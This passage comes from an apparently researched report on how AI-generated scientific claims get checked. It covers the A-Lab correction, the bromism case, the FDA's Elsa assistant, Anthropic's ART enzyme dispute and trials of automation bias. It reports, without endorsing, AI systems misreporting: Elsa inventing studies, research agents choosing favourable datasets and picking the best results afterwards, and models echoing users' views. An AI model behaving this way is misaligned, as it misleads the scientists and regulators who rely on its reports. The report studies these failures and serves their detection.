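Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted additional data and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the robots and the recipes, but it doesn't support the claim of discovery, which depended on identifying the products correctly.

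In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the reanalysis. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the success rate is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

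The correction largely settles the dispute over novelty in the critics' favour. In it, the A-Lab team does not concede that the lab usually misidentified its products, and part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a target as made whether the product is ordered or partly disordered. By that standard, a material known for decades can be a success. It is less certain whether all 36 identifications are right. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the original fits very poor, while the A-Lab team reports that it could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target.

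The one-sentence summary above the corrected article still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. A hurried reader, or a research agent that collects summaries, could pick up the withdrawn claim and miss the correction.

The same kind of error has since appeared elsewhere. Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen to demonstrate MatterGen, its AI model for designing materials. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known, was disordered, and had been in the model's training data.

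### How far checks of selected reports go

Leeman and colleagues examined every compound the A-Lab team said it had made, so their count covers the whole experiment, even if some of their judgments are open to dispute. The Kosmos checks covered only three reports and three hypotheses. They can show that particular claims are wrong and what kinds of mistake to look for, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often later reports will be wrong. Kosmos may reach different discoveries when it repeats a run, and its direction depends on how the scientist words the objective. Its figures also date from 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

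Checking statements one by one also misses omissions. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation did not consider whether Kosmos had chosen the most useful analyses. Every statement in a report could be marked as supported even if the report omitted a test that would have overturned its conclusion. The A-Lab's work lacked a proper comparison with known materials, and this went unnoticed until outside specialists examined it.

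A better estimate would require a random sample of runs, including the disappointing ones, and judges with no connection to the developer. Evaluators would also have to judge about 94 synthesis statements, five times as many as in the Kosmos check, to measure an accuracy of around 58% to within 10 percentage points. Checking each statement would require a specialist in the right field and, ideally, new data.

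## Incidents in medicine, regulation and biology

Investigators of an incident start with a harm or a complaint and have to work out what the AI system contributed. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how difficult this can be. A man poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT, staff at the US drug regulator complained that the agency's AI assistant invented studies, and biologists disputed a discovery that Anthropic credited to its Claude agents. The evidence varies in strength, from blood tests to anonymous testimony.

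### Sodium bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. During his first day in hospital he grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape. Doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic.

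His blood tests showed a negative *anion gap*. Doctors calculate this figure by subtracting the chloride and bicarbonate in a blood sample from the sodium, and it is normally positive. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. Since his sodium was normal, the doctors suspected that the chloride figure was wrong. The hospital's chloride test also responds to bromide, which is chemically similar, and reads too high when there is a lot of it. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that the most likely cause was *bromism*, or bromide poisoning. A separate test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3).

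As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) but could find advice only on cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After reading in a conversation with ChatGPT that bromide can take the place of chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after he left.

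Bromide is chemically similar to chloride and can replace it in some settings. Eichenberger and colleagues thought that ChatGPT was probably describing a non-dietary use, such as cleaning. But Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism' syndrome* explains that bromide builds up in the body and impairs nerve cells. A fact-checker who saw only the statement that bromide can replace chloride might find nothing wrong with it, even though it is dangerous as dietary advice. If the conversation went this way, ChatGPT's error was failing to specify where the replacement works or warn against eating bromide.

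The poisoning is well documented, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on the patient's account. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw his conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They therefore asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the patient's account more believable. However, their question as they describe it did not mention food, so the test doesn't show how ChatGPT would have answered a question about diet.

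Several conversations could explain what happened. ChatGPT may have recommended bromide as a food ingredient, in which case a more accurate model would have prevented the harm. It may have answered a general chemistry question, in which case it needed to ask what the bromide was for. Or the man may have ignored a warning, and a better answer might have made no difference. He was already distilling his own water and following an extremely restrictive diet, so he may have been unusually willing to experiment.

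Nobody with medical knowledge checked the plan before he tried it. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, referred Live Science to its terms of use, under which users should not treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, and said it aims to train its products to suggest seeking such advice. Terms of use are a weak safeguard, because someone who believes an answer has little reason to read them. Hospital doctors caught the problem after they noticed that his blood results were inconsistent and consulted outside specialists.

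Bromism also occurs without chatbots. In the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, bromism may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. Recent cases have involved dietary supplements and sedatives. The man could have found the same half-truth on a website, but a chatbot can ask questions. Eichenberger and colleagues presume that a medical professional would have asked why he wanted to replace chloride.

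### The FDA's assistant, Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, so an invented study in its files could affect many patients. In June 2025 the agency launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff based on Anthropic's Claude. FDA commissioner Martin Makary said Elsa was speeding up reviews of clinical trial plans. He quoted a reviewer who had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes.

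*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) draws on accounts from FDA staff who spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals. Two senior officials said that Elsa had named the wrong commissioner and chief counsel. Elsa's knowledge ended in April 2024, which explains why it named Robert Califf, Makary's predecessor, as commissioner. The cutoff does not explain the other mistake, because the chief counsel it named had left the agency in 2021.

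Several other employees told CNN that Elsa often made up studies or misrepresented research, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents …*. One said that it "hallucinates confidently" and was unreliable for anything that staff did not have time to double-check.

These are allegations, and neither Al-Faruque nor The Decoder identifies an invented study or a drug decision that relied on one. But Elsa probably did invent studies, because several employees described the same fault, which is common in language models, and the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate. There is much less reason to conclude that any invented study influenced an official decision.

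Walsh initially said, at a conference in June 2025, that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff are working on documents, because the system forces it to give citations. He later clarified to Regulatory Focus that this protection applied only when staff used Elsa with a library of documents, and that without one Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model (*FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*, 2025).

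Even the narrower claim is too strong. Requiring a model to cite its sources makes it harder for the model to invent one, but it can still misreport a real one, as in the agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked.

The most favourable account in Al-Faruque's article came from a reviewer who uploaded test reports to Elsa, asked questions about them, compared them with international standards and then checked the answers. Elsa made only two minor mistakes. This is encouraging, but the reviewer had to check the answers to know that the mistakes were minor. The good and bad accounts are compatible, since a model given the right document needs to rely less on memory than one answering an open question.

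Walsh also said that work passes through several layers of staff review before the FDA releases it. Such review catches an invented study only if somebody looks the study up. Five people could approve a fluent summary, each assuming that a colleague had opened the sources. The FDA gave its staff training and pop-up reminders to verify Elsa's output, and Elsa displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. These measures help, but they depend on staff having enough time to check, and the employee who spoke to CNN described a lack of time.

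Checking Elsa's citations need not cancel out the time it saves. Suppose Elsa takes six minutes, as in Makary's example, to draft a summary that cites 20 studies, and a reviewer takes three minutes to look up each one. The whole job then takes 66 minutes, which is still far less than two days. A proper review would take longer, because judging whether a study supports a claim is much slower than confirming that the study exists. But an agency that saves days on a task can spend a few hours on checking and still save time.

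Walsh promised significant updates, including new capabilities, within a month of the conference. He doubted that Elsa would ever have live internet access, because a connected system might leak companies' confidential data. This precaution is sensible, but it means that Elsa cannot search the web to confirm that a study exists when staff use it without a document library. New features would not necessarily fix this. Wider use of document libraries would probably reduce the number of invented studies, but Elsa could still misread real ones. These problems concern the FDA's own use of AI, which is separate from its rules for validating AI evidence that companies submit.

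### Anthropic's enzyme system

Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool, as an unusual series of repeats in the DNA of certain bacteria. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a similar-looking pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. This was the first published result from the biology research group Anthropic had formed that spring.

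In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, released before peer review, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search by AI agents for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team gave the agents, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed the work. The search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, without human input. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

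An agent made the discovery while following a secondary line of investigation. It was reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

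Anthropic's scientists then found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array is probably not inert. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on these RNAs. Nobody knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes.

The dispute is about whether the finding was new, how independently Claude made it and how much it matters. The critics did not accuse Claude of inventing the sequence. Other researchers can look for the repeats in the DNA, and the RNA measurements are evidence that does not depend on Claude's reading of the DNA.

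| Issue | What the evidence supports | What is disputed or unknown | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Earlier studies had identified the enzyme but, according to Anthropic, not the repeats or the partner protein | Whether an unpublished thesis had already described the same system | Dated drafts and analyses |
| Autonomy | An agent noticed the repeats during a search without human input | How much the result owed to human choices and expert knowledge | Full records of the prompts, the training and earlier attempts |
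| Significance | The array produces distinct RNAs during infection | What the system does and whether it is useful | Laboratory experiments |

#### Significance

Anthropic wrote that only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and that all of them are programmable and can perform operations such as cutting, copying or pasting DNA. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding a "Claude-led discovery" that might provide a new way to edit genes, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The resemblance is a good reason to do experiments, but it is weak evidence of what ART does because so few examples support the pattern. Biologists had to study those systems in the laboratory to learn how they work.

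In a widely shared post, the biologist Lucas Harrington objected to the word "discovery", according to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026). He argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing".

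Yoon and colleagues disagree with Harrington about which part of the work is hard. Standard software finds only the features it is programmed to look for. An expert can notice something unexpected, but no expert can read billions of sequences. If agents can notice unexpected patterns at that scale, they remove a bottleneck, even when a person still has to find out what the pattern means. The history of CRISPR supports both sides, because someone first noticed odd repeats, but these became useful only after other researchers worked out their function. "Claude found a promising pattern" would have been a fair description and would probably have caused less argument.

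#### Autonomy

Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents' traces support a narrow version of this claim, because they show that an agent recognized the repeats by reading the DNA. Yoon and colleagues also linked this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which makes it somewhat less likely, though still possible, that Claude was recalling a description it had seen before.

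The traces cannot show how much expert knowledge went into the search before it began. People chose the database and the type of enzyme. They also knew that in bacteria this enzyme often occurs with a partner protein and noncoding RNA, and ART's unusual features are of these kinds. Anthropic's announcement describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments, so the model may have absorbed some of the scientists' expertise in training. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that these systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". He noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

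#### Novelty

Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was already known and wrote that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the repeats and the partner protein. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (Martínez Ron, 2026), Mestre says that he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. Recul reports that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own.

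This raised the suspicion that Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre's conversations, and he said he would stop using the model. He later told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In a New York Times story reprinted by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

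Because Mestre's work is unpublished, outsiders cannot yet compare it with Anthropic's. Dated files could show that he saw the pattern first, but not that Claude learned it from him. The enzyme was already in the literature, so two groups studying it could easily have noticed the same repeats beside it. If Mestre found them independently, his work is further evidence that the pattern is real.

The agent's literature search was a reasonable check on novelty, but it could not find an unpublished thesis. Specialists in these enzymes might have known of the work. Peer review might also have led to more careful wording about novelty and autonomy, but Anthropic announced the result before peer review. It posted the preprint to bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers, on 11 October 2026, and by the middle of that month outside experts had not reviewed it.

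### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

The number of known incidents depends on how many people use a system, how often it makes errors, how often those errors cause harm, and how often someone recognizes and reports the harm. One published poisoning is what one would expect if there had been one case and doctors published every case they saw, or if there had been 100 cases and they published one in 100. In the bromide case, the doctors learned about ChatGPT only because the patient recovered enough to tell them. If he had not mentioned it, his case would have looked like an ordinary poisoning.

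Publicity can make a rare event seem common. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists five reports of this one poisoning, so anyone counting reports could mistake it for five cases. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticizes a New York Post headline for sensationalizing the journal article and notes that variations of the case have spread online. Live Science covered the case when it first appeared and again in *Diagnostic dilemma*.

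Walsh said in June 2025 that about 6,000 FDA staff used Elsa each week. If each of them asked ten questions a week, there would be 60 answers a week containing an invented study at a rate of one in 1,000, and six at a rate of one in 10,000. Either rate could lead several employees to complain, so complaints alone can't show which is closer to the truth. To measure the real rate, the FDA would need to check every citation in a random sample of answers.

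Successes are just as hard to generalize from. Kosmos's developers chose which discoveries to present, and ART was one of 19 reports that Claude's agents filed. Biologists would need to know how many of the other 18 held up before they could judge how often such a search produces a sound lead.

A single well-documented incident can still disprove a claim that something never happens. One invented study from a document library, for example, would refute Walsh's claim about Elsa. Incidents can also suggest what to measure. After the bromide case, a developer could ask a chatbot several hundred times about replacing chloride, mention food in half of the questions, and count how often it asks what the substitute is for or warns against eating bromide.

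## Trials of people working with AI advice

The FDA relied on several layers of staff review to catch Elsa's errors, and laboratories that use a research agent usually expect a scientist to read its report before anyone acts on it. Experiments can test this kind of human review by giving people wrong answers and counting how many they accept. *Overreliance* means trusting AI output more than its accuracy justifies. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

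### Strong wording in five languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong and how often people rely on them. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. The prompts included sample answers with phrases such as "I think" so that the models would also express confidence. Paid raters classified GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and a program trained on their ratings classified the Llama models' phrases. Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 15.2% were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to about 18% in Mandarin. For the two Llama models, 39% and 49% were wrong.

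The second part of the study covered French, German and Japanese, but not Mandarin, with 45 bilingual people for each language. Participants saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded openings 65.4% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

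Multiplying the two rates gives a rough risk that a strongly worded answer is wrong and a person relies on it. For GPT-4o, this is 0.113 × 0.663, or 7.5%, in English and 11.7% in Japanese. But the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, and the multiplication assumes that people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones. Participants never saw the answers, so they could not notice wrong ones. A reliance rate of 65% is also not obviously too high when about 85% of the answers are right. The appropriate rate depends on the consequences of an error, so a person could sensibly accept every answer for a pub quiz but should check every answer used to choose a drug dose.

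People tend to rely on plain statements, which express no level of confidence, even more than on strongly worded ones. This is more troubling for scientists because research reports consist largely of plain statements. Deleting "clearly" and "definitely" from an agent's report would therefore do little to make readers more careful. The agent would have to add doubt where it is due, and readers would have to notice it. GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

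### Physicians who received wrong advice

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether errors in AI recommendations mislead doctors who can compare the full recommendation with the patient's symptoms. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan took part in the summer of 2025, and each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Consulting GPT-4o's recommendations was optional. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

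| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been greater.

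The training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may have helped somewhat, but everyone received it, so the trial cannot show how untrained physicians would have done. The trial also had no group working without AI, and errors in half of the cases are far more than a doctor would normally meet. It therefore measures the effect of wrong advice, not whether doctors are better off without the tool. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

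### How much experience helps

An experiment with radiologists compared experienced physicians with inexperienced ones, which the abstract of the Pakistani trial does not do. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

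| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced on cases with misleading suggestions, but they still got over half of them wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the effect may be larger or smaller with a real product.

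*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, reached a more hopeful conclusion about doctors. The members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Written explanations from a language model made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, its prediction raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with an explanation and 8.6 points without one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 points without one.

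The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much, and the result is weak evidence for the resilience that Xu and colleagues infer from it. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images the AI also got right. But this label also fits a doctor who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis and makes a different wrong one. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, states that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", which is more than a comparison of two groups can support.

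Some participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving a diagnosis, and others gave their own diagnosis first. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the suggestion first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, so the reason to form an opinion first is the pattern of errors, not better overall accuracy.

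### Novices at the laboratory bench

In a laboratory, a plausible but wrong instruction eventually leads to a failed experiment. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone on a set of biology tasks over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

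Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three tasks, the trial's main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the completion rate by about three quarters and also with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none.

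Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most notably in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% without AI (P = 0.059). A pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but ran it because the completion rates were so low. People with AI also tended to get further into the tasks before stopping.

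The benefit was small, given that the models were outperforming experts on written tests of biology. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate, which helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often got specifics wrong, and a novice has little basis for noticing. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to do the physical work. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

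Newer models may well help novices more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But their result does show that a model's test scores poorly predict what a novice will achieve with it.

### Three ways to check an agent's report

A scientist with an agent's report usually has more time than a doctor with a case, and can choose how closely to check it. But Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed research agents and found that the most common design leaves people only to set the goal and judge the final product. They consider a review at the end inadequate and want scientists to examine logs and code along the way. Agents are unlikely to prompt them to do so. In a small experiment, an agent running on GPT-5-mini asked only one question across ten research tasks, although it could put questions to a user and its instructions encouraged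 it to seek feedback.

The table compares three forms of review for a report with 25 claims, roughly the length of one Kosmos report. No known study has timed all three on the same report, so the times are rough assumptions: an hour to read the report, 15 minutes to inspect the support for each claim and two hours to reproduce each claim.

| Form of review | Assumed time | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
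|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the finished report | 1 hour | Implausible claims, conclusions stronger than the reported data | Invented sources, numbers from the wrong experiment, faulty code |
| Inspecting code and sources | 6 hours | Invented or misread sources, misplaced numbers, code that differs from the stated method | Faulty choices that look reasonable in the code, analyses the agent never ran |
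| Reproducing claims without seeing the agent's support | 50 hours | Mistakes in handling or analysing the data, results that depend on one arbitrary choice | Faults in the data themselves, analyses the agent never ran |

Reading alone is a weak check for errors, even when experts review papers written by people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites experiments in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. An agent's report is probably harder to judge by its writing, because readers can no longer rely on clumsy prose as a sign of careless work.

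Inspection works best when the reviewer starts from a claim and traces it back to its source. Reading all 42,000 lines of code from an average Kosmos run would take 105 hours at 400 lines an hour. Sharpton and colleagues advise reading each cited paper as well as confirming that it exists. They also recommend testing code on a case with a known answer, since code can run without an error message and still be wrong. They warn against asking a model to verify its own citations, because it will confidently confirm the ones it made up.

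Reproducing a claim can expose mistakes that inspecting the code may miss. One Kosmos evaluator, working without Kosmos's code, found an apparent mix-up in the mouse data. But the evaluators knew Kosmos's result and might have stopped looking once they reached it. A stricter test would give a second analyst only the question and the data. If the two answers differ, somebody still has to inspect the code to find out which is wrong, so it makes sense to reproduce the claim first and inspect the code afterwards.

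Few laboratories will spend 50 hours checking every report. Suppose five of the 25 claims are wrong, about the rate found for Kosmos, and a scientist thoroughly checks five claims chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one error is 71%, but on average the scientist finds only one of the five. A random sample therefore helps the scientist decide whether to trust a report but leaves most of its errors uncorrected. To correct the report, the scientist should choose which claims to check by the consequences of their being wrong. Sharpton and colleagues recommend spot checks for low-stakes output in the researcher's own field, systematic checks for anything intended for publication, and outside help with whatever the researcher is not competent to judge, however reasonable it looks.

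Checking AI output takes up some of the time that AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. In a few weeks, their own AI agents produced more work on problems in optimization theory and physical science than the two researchers expected they could review in several months. The researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

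### From clinics to specialists

Specialists who check research agents should have some advantages over the people in these trials. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while a scientist can take days, rerun the analysis and ask a colleague. The novices often could not recognize a wrong answer, but an experienced biologist would immediately reject many of these answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers benefit more from the same models for this reason.

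Other differences make the specialist's job harder. Each medical case had a known answer, whereas a synthesis statement may be about something nobody has studied. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Scientists may also want the result to be true. Sharpton and colleagues consider it a warning sign when a finding fits the researcher's hypothesis perfectly, because models' answers tend to match their users' views.

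Better agents could also make reviewers less careful. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is usually right. In the trials with physicians and radiologists, the advice was wrong in half or nearly a third of the cases, depending on the trial. A scientist who has read 50 sound reports in a row may pay less attention to the next one than those participants paid to the advice.

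No known trial has tested how well biologists or chemists catch errors in a research agent's reports. Expert verdicts on such reports have also had little scrutiny. Alfaqeeh and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared judgments of agents' integrity, claim by claim, with labels from people who could not see those judgments.

The closest test comes from machine learning. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a paper written by their research agent and gave machine-learning researchers up to an hour to find them. Some had only the paper and its code, while others could also question an *audit agent*, a second AI system with access to the complete record of the work. The share of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high in the group with the audit agent. The *DiscoveryAgent* abstract gives a figure of 14 times for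 "valid errors", apparently a broader count.

This difference suggests that an hour with the paper and code is not enough for an unaided specialist. But a ratio does not show how many errors went unnoticed, and planted errors may be easier to find than those an agent makes itself. In a separate test, the auditor working alone scored 96.5% on a measure that combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its reports that were right. The people who used it may therefore have done little more than pass on its findings. If so, they are as exposed to automation bias as the physicians were. A future trial could test this by planting errors in the auditor's advice as well as in the paper.

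## Tests of methods for validating AI claims

The chance that a claim is true after passing a check depends on how accurate the check is and what share of the claims were true to begin with. If there are several checks, it also depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses about which genes affect a disease, and 50 of them are true. A test detects 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. It passes 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones (5% of 950), so only 46% of those that pass are right. With the same 5% error rate, half of the 1,000 hypotheses would have to be true for about 95% of those that pass to be right.

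| Stage | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one test | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| After a second, independent test | 32 | 2 | 93% |
| After a second test that shares half of the first test's errors | 32 | 25 | 56% |
| After repeating the first test on the same data | 40 | 48 | 46% |

An independent second test raises the share of passing hypotheses that are true to 93%, but it also rejects eight more true hypotheses. If half of the 48 false hypotheses passed the first test because of contaminated samples, and the second test uses the same samples, those 24 will pass again and the share will rise only to 56%.

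Making hypotheses easier to generate worsens the problem if a smaller share of them are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, eight true and about 50 false ones pass a single test, so 14% of those that pass are true.

### From the agent's records to another group's laboratory

Traceable citations and code are the least independent safeguard, because the reader retraces the agent's own steps. They can still expose choices that a finished paper leaves out. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation of two open-source research agents that found faults such as choosing favourable datasets and picking the best result afterwards. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these faults. Mo wants software to record this information automatically while the agent works, since nobody can reconstruct thousands of decisions later.

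A null model tests whether chance would have done as well on the same data, as in the radiation-biology audit of Kosmos. In an example from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an agent tested whether the DNA around a gene called MAK16 has unusually many known links to immune traits. It counted the links there and in 500 randomly chosen stretches of DNA of the same length. If ten of the 500 had at least as many links, the p-value would be about 2%. This comparison can mislead because some parts of the genome contain few genes and therefore few links to any trait, so an ordinary gene-rich region could look unusual beside them.

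Planned falsification means deciding in advance what result would count against a claim. For example, if a gene helps tomato plants survive drought, plants without it should wilt sooner. If they do not, that counts against the claim. The prediction needs to be fixed first because an AI agent can try many analyses in an afternoon. If it runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 64%.

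Held-out data are data that the agent has not seen when it makes its claim. A pattern that arose by chance in one group of patients usually won't appear in another. But if both groups come from the same hospital, a badly calibrated instrument affects them equally, so testing on the second group won't reveal the error. Held-out data also become less useful each time the agent tests against them, because an agent that revises its claim after each failed test gradually fits the claim to the data.

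A new experiment by another group can catch errors that no reanalysis would reveal, because it can use different samples, instruments and people. It may still miss an error caused by a faulty reagent if both groups bought the same one.

### AI critics that answer "uncertain"

Asking another AI system to criticize a claim is much cheaper than running a new experiment, but the critic may not be independent. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) points out that multi-agent debate systems usually run all their agents on the same base model. The agents then tend to agree with each other, which the paper calls "self-critique with theatrics".

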